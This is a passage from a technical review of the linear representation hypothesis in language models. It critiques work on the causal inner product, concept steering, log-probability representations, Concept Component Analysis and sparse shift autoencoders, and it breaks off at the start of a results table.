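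*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) gives reason to doubt the assumption for evaluative concepts. A thing can be both soft and cruel, yet people tend to rate soft things as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues used pairs of antonyms to build directions for 28 such concepts, then compared the positions of 301 words along them with human ratings. In Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across concepts. Whitening the token vectors, which is equivalent to using the causal inner product, lowered the average correlation by about 20%. They accept that whitening reduces side effects in steering, but object that some of the overlap it removes is part of the words' meaning.

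### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the framework on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents text in 4,096 dimensions. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts. Ten concern verbs (accept/accepts, begin/beginner), four are pairs of languages, and the others include male⇒female and country⇒capital. They could use only words that are single tokens, which left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept, including 11 for male⇒female.

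Park and colleagues first tested whether the differences for a concept share a direction. They left out one pair, estimated the direction from the rest, and projected the held-out difference onto it. They also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out differences aligned with the direction much more than the random ones did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as bus and seats.

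This is weaker evidence of parallel differences than it might seem. The average difference equals the average second word minus the average first word, so it stays the same however the words are paired. Held-out differences will tend to point along this vector whenever the two groups of words have different averages, even if the individual differences are far from parallel. Thing⇒color passed the test with pairs such as ant and black, which differ in more than one concept. Perhaps it passed because colour words resemble one another, while the parts of different things have less in common. Another possible factor is how often the words appear together. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists work that found linear representations for relations whose words often co-occur, such as country and capital, but not for those whose words co-occur less often,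 such as company and CEO.

In the second test, Park and colleagues used the directions as probes on 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia, which were not counterfactual pairs. The French⇒Spanish direction, estimated from words alone, separated the two sets, but the male⇒female direction did not. This is better evidence, because computing a direction from a few dozen words does not guarantee that it will separate whole passages.

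In the third test, Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 on 15 contexts written by ChatGPT, such as "Long live the", after which the model's most likely next word was "king". They computed context-side directions as $\Sigma^{-1}\bar u_W$ and added them with a multiplier $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.4. The male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" about the same. The lower⇒upper direction, for capitalization, raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" and left those of "queen" against "king" about the same. The French⇒Spanish direction changed neither.

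However, the steering vector is added at the last layer, where it changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by its dot product with $u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})$. This change is the same in every context, so the 15 contexts provide only one measurement. Since $\bar z_W = \Sigma^{-1}\bar u_W$, that measurement is the causal inner product of the concept's direction with the difference vector of one word pair. The test therefore adds no independent evidence beyond a direct check that separable concepts are orthogonal.

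The model's most likely words depend on the context. After "Long live the", "queen" ranked first from $\alpha = 0.2$, and "king" had dropped out of the top five by 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" ranked first and "queen" second at 0.3 and 0.4, so the text became feminine but less specifically about monarchs.

### Odds within a pair and probabilities overall

Theorem 2.5 allows this drift because it fixes only the odds within certain pairs. Suppose that after "He is my" the scores are 2 for "father", 0 for "mother" and 1 for "friend". Steering lowers "father" by 1, raises "mother" by 1 and leaves "friend" unchanged. All three words now have a probability of one third, so the probability of "friend" has risen from about 0.24 even though its score is the same.

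Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a later paper that includes all three authors of the original, raise this objection to the earlier method. They propose dual steering, which moves in small steps. Given a probe $\beta$ for the concept, each step $\Delta z$ solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u\mid z)\,\Delta z = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number and the covariance weights each token by its current probability. The earlier method also multiplies a vector by an inverse covariance, but it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and never updates the matrix. In practice, Park, Nief and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to the covariance, because it is often close to singular when the model is confident.

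In tests on Gemma 3 4B, with concepts such as English⇒French and verb⇒past, both dual steering and simply adding the probe vector brought the target concept to a high probability, but adding the vector moved more probability to unrelated words. Dual steering provably changes the unrelated part of the distribution as little as possible if the probe determines the probability of the concept and the distribution splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Real probes may not meet the first condition.

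### How much orthogonality proves

Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product between every two of the 27 directions. Most values were close to zero, and the larger ones were mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the verb concepts or the language pairs. They were surprised that the ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, although there the frequent⇒infrequent direction overlapped with those of many concepts it should be separable from. In Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product showed a sensible pattern.

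They also checked the vocabulary assumption by plotting $\bar z_W\cdot u$ against $\bar z_Z\cdot u$ for all 32,000 tokens. The two quantities were uncorrelated for gender and language, and correlated for two verb concepts. But if we compute the context-side directions as $\Sigma^{-1}\bar u$, the covariance of the two quantities is $\bar u_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar u_Z$, which is the causal inner product. The plot would therefore show no correlation for any two concepts whose directions are orthogonal under $\Sigma^{-1}$, whether or not the assumption is true.

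*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that near-zero cosines are not surprising. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.016 in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening brings token vectors even closer to orthogonal. The paper also reruns the code from a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts in Gemma 2B. Nonsense categories made of unrelated words gave the same near-orthogonality as real ones, and so did random, untrained token vectors. Joy and sadness were also nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

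The critique is convincing about the zeros, and Lee and colleagues also conclude that it weakens the evidence from orthogonality. But *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found similar hierarchical structure in Gemma 2B's token vectors with and without whitening, so whitening may not explain all such geometry. The paper attributes the pattern to word co-occurrence.

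The values that are not near zero are more informative, but some of them could also arise from random token vectors. The directions for verb⇒third person and verb⇒-ing both subtract base forms such as "accept" and "add", so they will overlap if the two lists share those words. The overlap between lower⇒upper and every language pair except French⇒Spanish is more telling. Park and colleagues suggest that French⇒Spanish is the exception because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have their own.

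### A test across eight languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B in *When Language Representations Interact*, a June 2026 workshop paper. They studied all 28 pairings of four Germanic and four Romance languages, along with three non-linguistic concepts. They used single-token word translations as approximate counterfactual pairs.

Most language pairs passed the held-out alignment test. Pairs of closely related languages did worse, and the Dutch–Swedish direction was weak, though still better than chance. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening alone can produce this in a high-dimensional space, so they base their argument on the exceptions, which followed known similarities between languages. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese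 direction partly separated French contexts from Spanish ones, and directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation.

These results may not bear on causal separability as Park and colleagues define it. English⇒French and German⇒Dutch have no language in common, but we can't set them independently, because no word is both French and German in the required sense. The definition therefore doesn't predict that their directions will be orthogonal. The results also fit a simpler account, in which each language has its own vector and these vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. The directions for two language pairs would then have a cosine of 0 if the pairs share no language, and ½ or −½ if they share one. The exceptions would show which languages' vectors are not quite at right angles.

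Marinov and colleagues also found that the languages in a family form the corners of a simplex, a triangle generalised to more dimensions. This adds little, since the earlier critique also found simplices for random categories. In their steering tests, adding a direction shifted the log-odds as expected, but control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the model splits words into tokens.

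### Concepts without word pairs

The definitions apply directly only to concepts that a single token can express. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that, for most of the models they examined, less than 1% of the dictionary forms in a large multilingual word database are single tokens. Even "princess" is two tokens in LLaMA-2, so it has no token vector of its own. Words can also share a token. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so all three use the same vector. Park and colleagues can drop multi-token words, but they have no remedy for shared tokens, which they say add a lot of noise. Valois and colleagues extend the framework by representing a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors.

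Some concepts have no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives truthfulness as an example, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. The paper also points out that a word pair can fit several concepts. King and queen differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Adding the pair man and woman rules out the other two readings, but only because we already know which concept we want and can choose pairs that share no other difference.

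For concepts like truthfulness, we would have to use the context-side definition with pairs of sentences. Each pair must leave every separable concept unchanged, including concepts that nobody has thought to check. Deriving the direction from the vocabulary avoids sentence pairs, but the proof requires as many mutually separable concepts as the model has dimensions. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, and Park and colleagues estimated 27 directions, several of which are not separable from one another. The theorems also assume that the directions and the inner product exist, and don't show that a trained model has them.

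## From the concepts behind a text to the model's representation of it

Other researchers have tried to derive the existence of concept directions in a trained model rather than assume it. They specify a process by which hidden concepts produce text, then work out what a model must have learned if it predicts that text well.

### Linear directions from gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this kind. In its model, a text determines the values of some binary concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is about royalty, but not whether it is masculine or feminine. The next token determines the values of all the concepts, because each combination of values has its own token.

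Jiang and colleagues' first result applies when the odds of a concept are the same after every text that does not determine it, which is true if the concepts are independent. For every such text, queen minus king then has the same dot product with the text's representation as reine minus roi does. The two differences must therefore be equal, apart from components perpendicular to all those representations. Jiang and colleagues consider equal odds too strict an assumption for real language.

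Their second result covers texts that do settle a concept, when the model is trained by gradient descent, the standard algorithm. If a text is certainly about a woman, "king" has probability zero after it. A softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart. If the context representations stay fixed, every feminine-minus-masculine difference has to separate the same feminine contexts from the same masculine ones. Gradient descent converges to the direction that separates them with the widest margin, so all the differences end up parallel.

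If training also adjusts the context representations, and these start as orthogonal vectors of equal length, the difference between the two contexts' representations converges to that direction too. Predictions alone could not guarantee this, because they leave the matrix $S$ undetermined. In this account, the training algorithm narrows the possible choices of $S$.

The gradient-descent theorems cover only a simplified part of training, in which each text determines one concept and leaves the rest open. When Jiang and colleagues simulated the full task with three to seven concepts, differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more, both within each space and between the two spaces. In LLaMA-2, they compared the differences between translated sentences with the token-vector differences for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. Matching concepts aligned better than non-matching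 ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

### Representations as log-probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, leave the training algorithm out and try to derive linearity from the predictions alone. In their model, hidden concepts generate both the text $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$P(x,y) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(x\mid c)\,P(y\mid c)$$

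Here $c$ is a complete combination of concept values, such as feminine, French and formal. The concepts are discrete and can depend on one another in any way, and a text need not reveal all of them. The restrictive assumption is that the next token depends on the text only through $c$. If a story introduces a character called Zara, the concepts have to include her name, because having introduced her makes "Zara" more likely later on.

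Liu and colleagues also assume that training has succeeded, so that the model's probabilities are the true ones. By Bayes' rule, every combination $c$ then satisfies

$$\log P(y\mid x) = \log P(c\mid x) + \log P(y\mid c) - \log P(c\mid x,y)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $c$, so we can average the right side over all combinations, using $P(c\mid y)$ as the weights. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token $y_0$ gives

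$$z(x)\cdot\big(u(y)-u(y_0)\big) = \sum_c \big[P(c\mid y)-P(c\mid y_0)\big]\log P(c\mid x) + k_y - r_y(x)$$

The constant $k_y$ depends only on the two tokens. The correction $r_y(x)$ collects the terms that contain $\log P(c\mid x,y)$ and $\log P(c\mid x,y_0)$.

As in the earlier proof of identifiability up to a linear map, the diversity condition provides $d$ tokens whose differences from $y_0$ form an invertible matrix $G$, so we can solve for $z(x)$. If the corrections are small enough to drop, the result is Theorem 3.1:

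$$z(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b, \qquad A = G^{-\top}L$$

The list $\ell(x)$ contains $\log P(c\mid x)$ for every combination $c$, and each row of $L$ contains the differences $P(c\mid y)-P(c\mid y_0)$ for one of the $d$ tokens. This looks like the linear representation hypothesis, $z = Ac$, but with log-probabilities in place of concept values. The matrix also has a column for every combination instead of every concept, so ten binary concepts need 1,024 columns.

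### When the correction is small

Three further conditions are meant to make the corrections negligible. One of them, near-invertibility, requires the text and the next token together to almost determine the concepts. Given both, the total probability $\varepsilon$ of all combinations of concepts except the most likely one must approach zero.

The total-variation condition requires that, for each token $y$ used in the proof, the total variation distance between $P(c\mid y)$ and $P(c\mid y_0)$ shrink faster than $1/|\log\varepsilon|$, where $y_0$ is the reference token. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The condition means that learning which of the two tokens occurred should barely change the probabilities of the concepts.

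The coverage condition is similar, but the text stays fixed. Exchanging one token for the other may change the log-probability of any combination by at most $\delta$, which must also approach zero. Liu and colleagues find these conditions plausible because a token usually reflects only a few concepts, and each concept can appear in many tokens.

The coverage condition is stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the change it limits is

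$$\log\frac{P(y\mid c)}{P(y_0\mid c)} - \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}$$

Only the first term depends on $c$. If the whole expression stays within $\delta$ of zero for every $c$, the odds between the two tokens are nearly the same whichever concepts are present, and their log-odds vary by at most $2\delta$ across texts. The log-odds of these $d$ tokens determine $z(x)$, so the proof discards terms that may be as large as $\delta$ to explain quantities that vary by at most $2\delta$. It therefore doesn't show that the log-probabilities account for most of the representation.

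The formula can be accurate even when the total-variation condition fails. Suppose gender is the only concept, "queen" occurs only in feminine texts, and "king" only in masculine ones. The odds of "queen" against "king" are then a fixed multiple of the odds of feminine against masculine, so the correction is exactly zero. Yet this case violates the condition as badly as possible, because each token completely determines the concept.

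The match gets worse as tokens become less informative about the concept. Suppose instead that the next word is "queen" 90% of the time if the concept is feminine and "king" 90% of the time if it is masculine. When the probability of feminine rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the concept's log-odds rise by 2.4, but the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by only 0.6. The representation has to follow the word odds because the model predicts words.

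### What a pair of texts isolates

If the formula holds, it explains why pairs that differ in one concept share a direction. Liu and colleagues also assume that each text alone nearly determines its concepts. For two texts, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that differ only in gender, the probability of a combination of concepts is then roughly the probability of its gender times the probability of its other concepts, so its logarithm is roughly a sum of two parts. The part for the other concepts is the same for both texts and cancels when we subtract one logarithm from the other.

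Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of feminine given $x_0$ and $x_1$. Let $a_1$ be the sum of the columns of $A$ for the feminine combinations, and $a_0$ the sum for the masculine ones. What remains is

$$z(x_1)-z(x_0) \approx a_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + a_0\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Each row of $L$ subtracts one probability distribution from another, so its entries add up to zero. The columns of $A$ therefore also add up to zero, which means that $a_0 = -a_1$, and

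$$z(x_1)-z(x_0) \approx a_1\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

For every gender pair, the difference between the two representations is a multiple of the same vector, $a_1$, and the multiple is the change in log-odds. If the probability of feminine goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the odds go from 1:9 to 9:1 and the log-odds go from about −2.2 to 2.2, so the representation moves by about $4.4\,a_1$.

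Under $z = Ac$, changing the gender concept shifted the representation by a fixed amount. Here, the position along the gender direction depends on how probable the concept is given the text. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the representation by $2.2\,a_1$. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the representation by $2.4\,a_1$, even though both texts are clearly feminine. If a text about a woman gives no hint of her gender, its position still depends on the evidence in the text, regardless of her actual gender.

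Steering with the same vector can therefore make feminine likely in one text and leave another almost unaffected. Adding $4.4\,a_1$ corresponds to multiplying the odds of feminine by 81, which raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 but a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.075.

It also makes clean pairs harder to find. Changing "he" to "she" in the sentence about the monarch of England slightly changes the probabilities of different centuries. Suppose the probability of some century rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Its log-odds then rise by 2.3, which is more than half of the 4.4 for gender. The proof treats such changes as vanishing because the probabilities are small, but the representation depends on their logarithms. For the difference to contain only gender, the log-odds of the other concepts must stay the same, even for very unlikely values.

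### Tests with known and unknown concepts

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory in simulations, where they knew the concepts. They drew random causal graphs over binary concepts and turned each combination of concept values into a scrambled set of binary observations. They trained a small network to predict one hidden observation from the others. With three concepts, a linear classifier predicted the concepts from the network's representation more accurately as the number of observations grew. The classifier also worked with four to eight concepts, on both sparser and denser graphs.

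These results show that concepts become linearly readable when the observations contain enough information about them, but not that the representation is linear in log-probabilities. In a simulation, one could calculate the log-probabilities and compare them with the representation directly, which would be a stronger test than classification accuracy.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues could test the theorem on language models only through its consequences. For each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, they computed a direction from the differences between the representations of paired words and fitted a linear classifier to the same representations. They scaled the directions and the classifiers' weight vectors to length 1, then took the dot product of every direction with every weight vector. The theory predicts values near 1 when the direction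 and the classifier belong to the same concept, and lower otherwise.

They found this pattern in Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. It persisted when they used half of the word pairs for the directions and the other half for the classifiers, and it differed clearly from a shuffled-label baseline. Eight more contrasts, including good/bad and authentic/fake, gave similar results.

But the results fit $z = Ac$ just as well as they fit the log-probability account. As in the earlier probe example, a classifier points along the difference between the two groups' averages whenever both groups have similar, roughly round scatter. Low values for unrelated concepts are also unsurprising in so many dimensions. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need to check, using texts that give graded evidence for a concept, whether the representation moves in proportion to the log-odds.

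The theorem also covers only the last layer. Liu and colleagues point out that linear structure often appears in the middle layers and can weaken or change before it reaches the output.

### From combinations to single concepts

The list $\ell(x)$ is awkward to use because each entry is the log-probability of a combination of concepts, such as "feminine, French and formal". Even if we knew $A$ and could invert it, we would recover only these entries. To get the log-probability of "feminine", we would have to exponentiate the entries for all the feminine combinations, add them up and take the logarithm of the sum, which we can't do with a matrix.

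Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a January 2026 paper with the same first author, replace the combinations with single concepts:

$$z(x) \approx A'\,\big[\log P(c_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log P(c_m\mid x)\big] + b$$

Each block of the list has one entry for each value of a concept, so five binary concepts need 10 entries instead of the 32 needed to cover every combination of values. If this holds, a linear map could in principle extract each concept's log-probabilities.

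The extra condition is that the text alone must almost completely determine all the concepts. Formally, the conditional entropy $H(c\mid x)$, which measures the uncertainty about the concepts that remains after reading the text, must approach zero. Theorem 3.1 required this only of the text and the next token together, although its corollary for pairs already needed the stronger version. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves the ruler's gender open until a next word such as "queen" settles it. The new condition therefore excludes texts that leave open something the next word will reveal, which are central to Jiang and colleagues' model.

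Even very low uncertainty doesn't ensure that the logarithms for single concepts add up to those for combinations. Suppose that, given some text, the probabilities are

| | Not French | French |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Feminine | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |

French and feminine each have a probability of 0.0099. Multiplying these gives about 0.0001 for the two together, which is 100 times too small. The error in the logarithm is 4.6, larger than the whole shift in the gender example.

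Another problem with the proof is that it discards the correction using a lemma about $\log P(c\mid x)$, but the correction contains $\log P(c\mid x,y)$. The lemma instead shows that the sum kept in the theorem goes to zero. As it stands, the proof doesn't establish the approximation.

### Concept Component Analysis against sparse autoencoders

The theory nevertheless suggests a method, which Liu, Gao and colleagues call Concept Component Analysis, or ConCA. It is meant to recover each concept's log-probabilities from the representations without labels. The formula alone can't determine them, because $A'$ is unknown and many mixtures of concepts fit equally well. ConCA therefore assumes that only a few concepts are probable in any one text.

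Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this task, rely on a similar idea. These networks learn to rebuild each representation from a few directions out of a large learned set, and most penalise or limit the strengths of those directions. In ConCA these strengths stand for log-probabilities, where zero means certainty rather than absence, so ConCA penalises their exponentials instead. Its encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step. Sparsity can make such a decomposition unique under certain conditions, but Liu, Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether $A'$ meets them.

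To compare the methods, they fitted a linear classifier to the word pairs for each of the 27 concepts and used its output as an estimate of the concept's log-odds. For each method, they then found which of its 32,768 learned features best matched each concept, and averaged the correlations. The table compares the best of the three autoencoders with two versions of ConCA, which differ in how they normalise the features.

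| Model | ConCA, layer normalisation | ConCA, batch normalisation | Best sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

ConCA's advantage seems to come largely from the choice of normalisation, though Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute it to the method's theoretical basis. Both versions of ConCA penalise exponentials, but the one with batch normalisation does only about as well as the best autoencoder. ConCA also replaces the exponential with a smoother function in practice, because the exponential is numerically unstable. When Liu, Gao and colleagues limited the activations of Pythia 70M so that they could use the true exponential, the correlation was about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the substitute. The scoring may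 also favour ConCA, since it exponentiates the features of both ConCA and the autoencoders before correlating them.

In a simulation with five known concepts, ConCA reached a correlation of 0.81 and the autoencoder 0.64. Liu, Gao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features for 113 datasets, using 4 to 128 examples per dataset. ConCA often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets that tested the classifiers on altered text, such as translations, ConCA scored higher in almost every comparison.

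The 27 concepts are mostly about grammar and translation, so Liu, Gao and colleagues added 23 others, covering sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness, stance, politeness and intensity. They report 50 word pairs for each but list 30 for general⇒specific. ConCA again had higher correlations than the autoencoders at all three sizes of Pythia, and the gap was largest in the smallest model.

Each pair is meant to differ in only one concept, but some clearly differ in more. Toxic⇒polite pairs "idiot" with "friend", real⇒fictional pairs "doctor" with "wizard", and concrete⇒abstract pairs "chair" with "justice". A classifier fitted to such pairs may respond to several concepts, and a feature that closely matches the classifier may mix the same concepts.

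## Recovering directions from pairs that differ in several concepts

A pair such as "doctor" and "wizard" changes several concepts at once, so the difference between the two representations mixes several directions. A collection of such pairs can still determine each direction separately if different pairs change different concepts. To see how, we return to the equation that the linear representation hypothesis gives for the difference between two texts:

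$$\Delta z = A\,\Delta c$$

We can compute the representation difference $\Delta z$, but we know neither the matrix $A$ nor the concept shift $\Delta c$. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out of $\Delta z$, so from here on $A$ contains only the columns for the $m$ concepts that change in at least one pair.

### What clean and mixed pairs determine

Suppose the concepts are gender, language and formality, with directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. One clean pair for each concept would determine $A$ up to the scale of each column.

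An informal English text about a man and an informal French text about a woman differ in both language and gender. If each concept changes by 1, the difference is $\Delta z = a_1 + a_2$. We could still calculate $A$ from mixed pairs like this one if we knew the concept shift $\Delta c$ for every pair, by solving the linear equations $\Delta z = A\,\Delta c$, as long as the shifts spanned all three dimensions.

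If we don't know the shifts, the equations have many solutions. For any invertible matrix $L$,

$$A\,\Delta c = (AL)(L^{-1}\Delta c)$$

so the columns of $AL$ explain the differences just as well as the columns of $A$ do. The pairs determine only the space that the columns span, which is identifiability up to a linear map.

In an intermediate case, we know which concepts change in each pair but not by how much. The differences for pairs that change gender and language span the plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$, and those for pairs that change language and formality span the plane through $a_2$ and $a_3$. If the three directions are linearly independent, the two planes meet only in the line through $a_2$, which gives us the language direction even though no pair changes language alone.

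That method requires pairs already sorted into groups. Joshi and colleagues designed their sparse shift autoencoder to work on unsorted pairs.

### The sparse shift autoencoder

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns each difference $\Delta z$ into a short list of numbers $\hat c$, called a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the difference from it:

$$\hat c = W_e(\Delta z - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \widehat{\Delta z} = W_d\,\hat c + b_d$$

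The code is an estimate of the concept shift, and the columns of $W_d$ are the candidate concept directions. Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction, subject to a limit $\beta$ on the average number of non-zero entries in the code:

$$\min\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z}\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\,\|\hat c\|_0 \le \beta$$

where $\|\hat c\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries.

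Ordinary sparse autoencoders encode single texts instead of differences. Classical theory does guarantee a unique sparse decomposition in some cases, but it generally requires the directions to be close to orthogonal. Joshi and colleagues doubt that this holds for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Their own guarantee lets the directions overlap, and places conditions on the pairs instead. It makes four assumptions:

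1. The representation is linear in the concepts, $z = Ac$.
2. The columns of $A$ for the concepts that vary are linearly independent. The number of varying concepts therefore can't exceed the number of dimensions.
3. The concept shifts span all $m$ dimensions.
4. For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change every other concept. Also, among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the sizes of the changes must have a continuous distribution with a density, so that they don't cancel in any fixed weighted sum except with probability zero.

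Proposition 1 covers training without the limit $\beta$ and uses only the first three assumptions. Perfect reconstruction is possible, because the decoder could use $A$ itself and the encoder could use its pseudo-inverse. Every optimal solution must then reconstruct perfectly too. Leaving out the constant terms, as the proof does, we have $W_dW_eA\,\Delta c = A\,\Delta c$ for every shift in the data. The shifts span the whole space, so $W_dW_eA = A$. The square matrix $W_eA$ must be invertible, since otherwise the product would have lower rank than $A$. If we call its inverse $L$, then

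$$W_d = AL, \qquad \hat c = L^{-1}\Delta c$$

This is the same freedom as before. Reconstruction alone can't tell the concepts from mixtures of them.

Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets the limit $\beta$ to the true average number of concepts that change in a pair. Under these conditions, $L$ can only reorder and rescale the concepts. The true concepts give perfect reconstruction within the limit, so every optimal solution must do the same. The code $L^{-1}\Delta c$ therefore can't have more non-zero entries on average than $\Delta c$.

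Each entry of the code is a weighted sum of the concept changes. By the continuity condition, the sum is zero only when every concept with a non-zero weight stays the same. Because $L^{-1}$ is invertible, we can match each concept to a different entry in which it has a non-zero weight. That entry is non-zero whenever the concept changes, and to stay within the limit, it must be zero whenever the concept stays the same. Every other concept changes in some pair where this one stays the same, so no other concept can have a non-zero weight in that entry. Each entry therefore contains only one concept.

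### An example in which no pair isolates a concept

Suppose a third of the pairs change gender and language, a third change language and formality, and a third change gender and formality. No pair changes only one concept, but the fourth assumption can still hold. The pairs that leave gender unchanged change both language and formality, and the same pattern holds for the other two concepts.

Every pair changes two concepts, so each true shift has two non-zero entries. Suppose the autoencoder replaces the second entry with the sum of the first two, giving the code $(\Delta c_1,\ \Delta c_1 + \Delta c_2,\ \Delta c_3)$.

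| Concepts that change | Non-zero entries, true shift | Non-zero entries, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and language | 2 | 2 |
| Language and formality | 2 | 2 |
| Gender and formality | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 7/3 |

The extra entry comes from the last group, where language stays the same but the mixed entry responds to gender. The constraint rules this code out at $\beta = 2$ but would allow it at $\beta = 7/3$ or more. With $\beta$ below 2, perfect reconstruction would be impossible. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how many concepts change in an average pair. In practice, Joshi and colleagues choose $\beta$ by training the autoencoder from several random starting points and looking for settings where the results agree.

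To reconstruct the differences from the mixed code, the decoder has to use different directions:

$$\Delta z = \Delta c_1\,(a_1 - a_2) + (\Delta c_1 + \Delta c_2)\,a_2 + \Delta c_3\,a_3$$

The second entry of the code mixes gender and language, but the second direction is still $a_2$, which changes only language. The first direction is wrong because adding it would make a text both more feminine and less French, even though the first entry of the code measures gender perfectly. Measuring a concept accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a steering vector that changes only that concept.

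The example also shows why the sizes of the changes matter. Suppose gender always rises by exactly as much as language falls in the first group. The mixed entry is then zero throughout that group, so the average for the mixed code drops to 2, and the constraint no longer separates the mixed code from the true shift. Concepts with only two values, which don't satisfy the continuity condition, can easily produce such coincidences.

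### When concepts always change together

Suppose that some pairs change both gender and language, and the rest change only formality. The pairs that leave gender unchanged never change language, so the fourth assumption fails. The mixed code from the example has two non-zero entries in the first group and one in the second, just like the true shift. However many pairs of these kinds we collect, they determine $a_3$ and the plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$, but not which directions in that plane are $a_1$ and $a_2$.

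The assumption can also fail when every group looks different. Suppose that some pairs change only the length of a response, while others change both its length and whether it is a refusal. The first group isolates length, but refusal never changes without it. With $\Delta c_1$ for length and $\Delta c_2$ for refusal,

$$\Delta c_1\,a_1 + \Delta c_2\,a_2 = (\Delta c_1 + \Delta c_2)\,a_1 + \Delta c_2\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

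The code on the right is as sparse as the true shift. The pairs that isolate length, the unwanted concept, determine the length direction, but we could still add any multiple of it to the refusal direction without making the fit worse or the code less sparse. To determine the refusal direction, we would need pairs in which refusal changes and length doesn't.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one can pair any two texts from a dataset at random. That would produce many combinations of changes, but it would lose much of the advantage of using differences. Every concept that varies across the dataset would vary within some pair, and there may be more of these concepts than the representation has dimensions. Some properties, such as the exact topic, might differ in almost every random pair. For each concept, the fourth assumption requires pairs in which that concept stays the same,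 so researchers may still have to choose the pairs carefully.

### Tests with known concepts

Joshi and colleagues first tested the autoencoder on artificial data that met their assumptions. They generated concept shifts, multiplied them by a dense matrix and tried to recover the shifts from the result. To score the recovery, they matched learned entries to known concepts one to one and averaged the absolute correlations. This score is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and a perfect match scores 1. With three concepts and at most two changing in a pair, the autoencoder scored 0.999, while a version without the sparsity constraint scored 0.873. With ten concepts and at most seven changing, the scores were 0.993 and 0.769.

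These results also support limiting the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which the proof doesn't cover. Joshi and colleagues use this limit because training can't directly limit the number of non-zero entries, which changes in jumps. They also keep each decoder column at length 1, because otherwise the network could satisfy the limit by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns.

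They then used final-layer representations from Gemma-2-2B. Four of their datasets contain pairs of words, roughly 100 to 200 pairs each:

- English and French names for household objects.
- Masculine and feminine words, such as "king" and "queen".
- Words that differ in gender, language or both, with equal numbers of each kind.
- Names of professions in English and either French or German, which Joshi and colleagues call the correlated dataset.

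The other four come from existing collections on truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, refusal, and gender and profession in short biographies (Bias in Bios). The table compares the sparse shift autoencoder with GemmaScope, a public set of sparse autoencoders trained on a large body of text, and with a linear probe trained on the concept labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
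|---|---|---|---|
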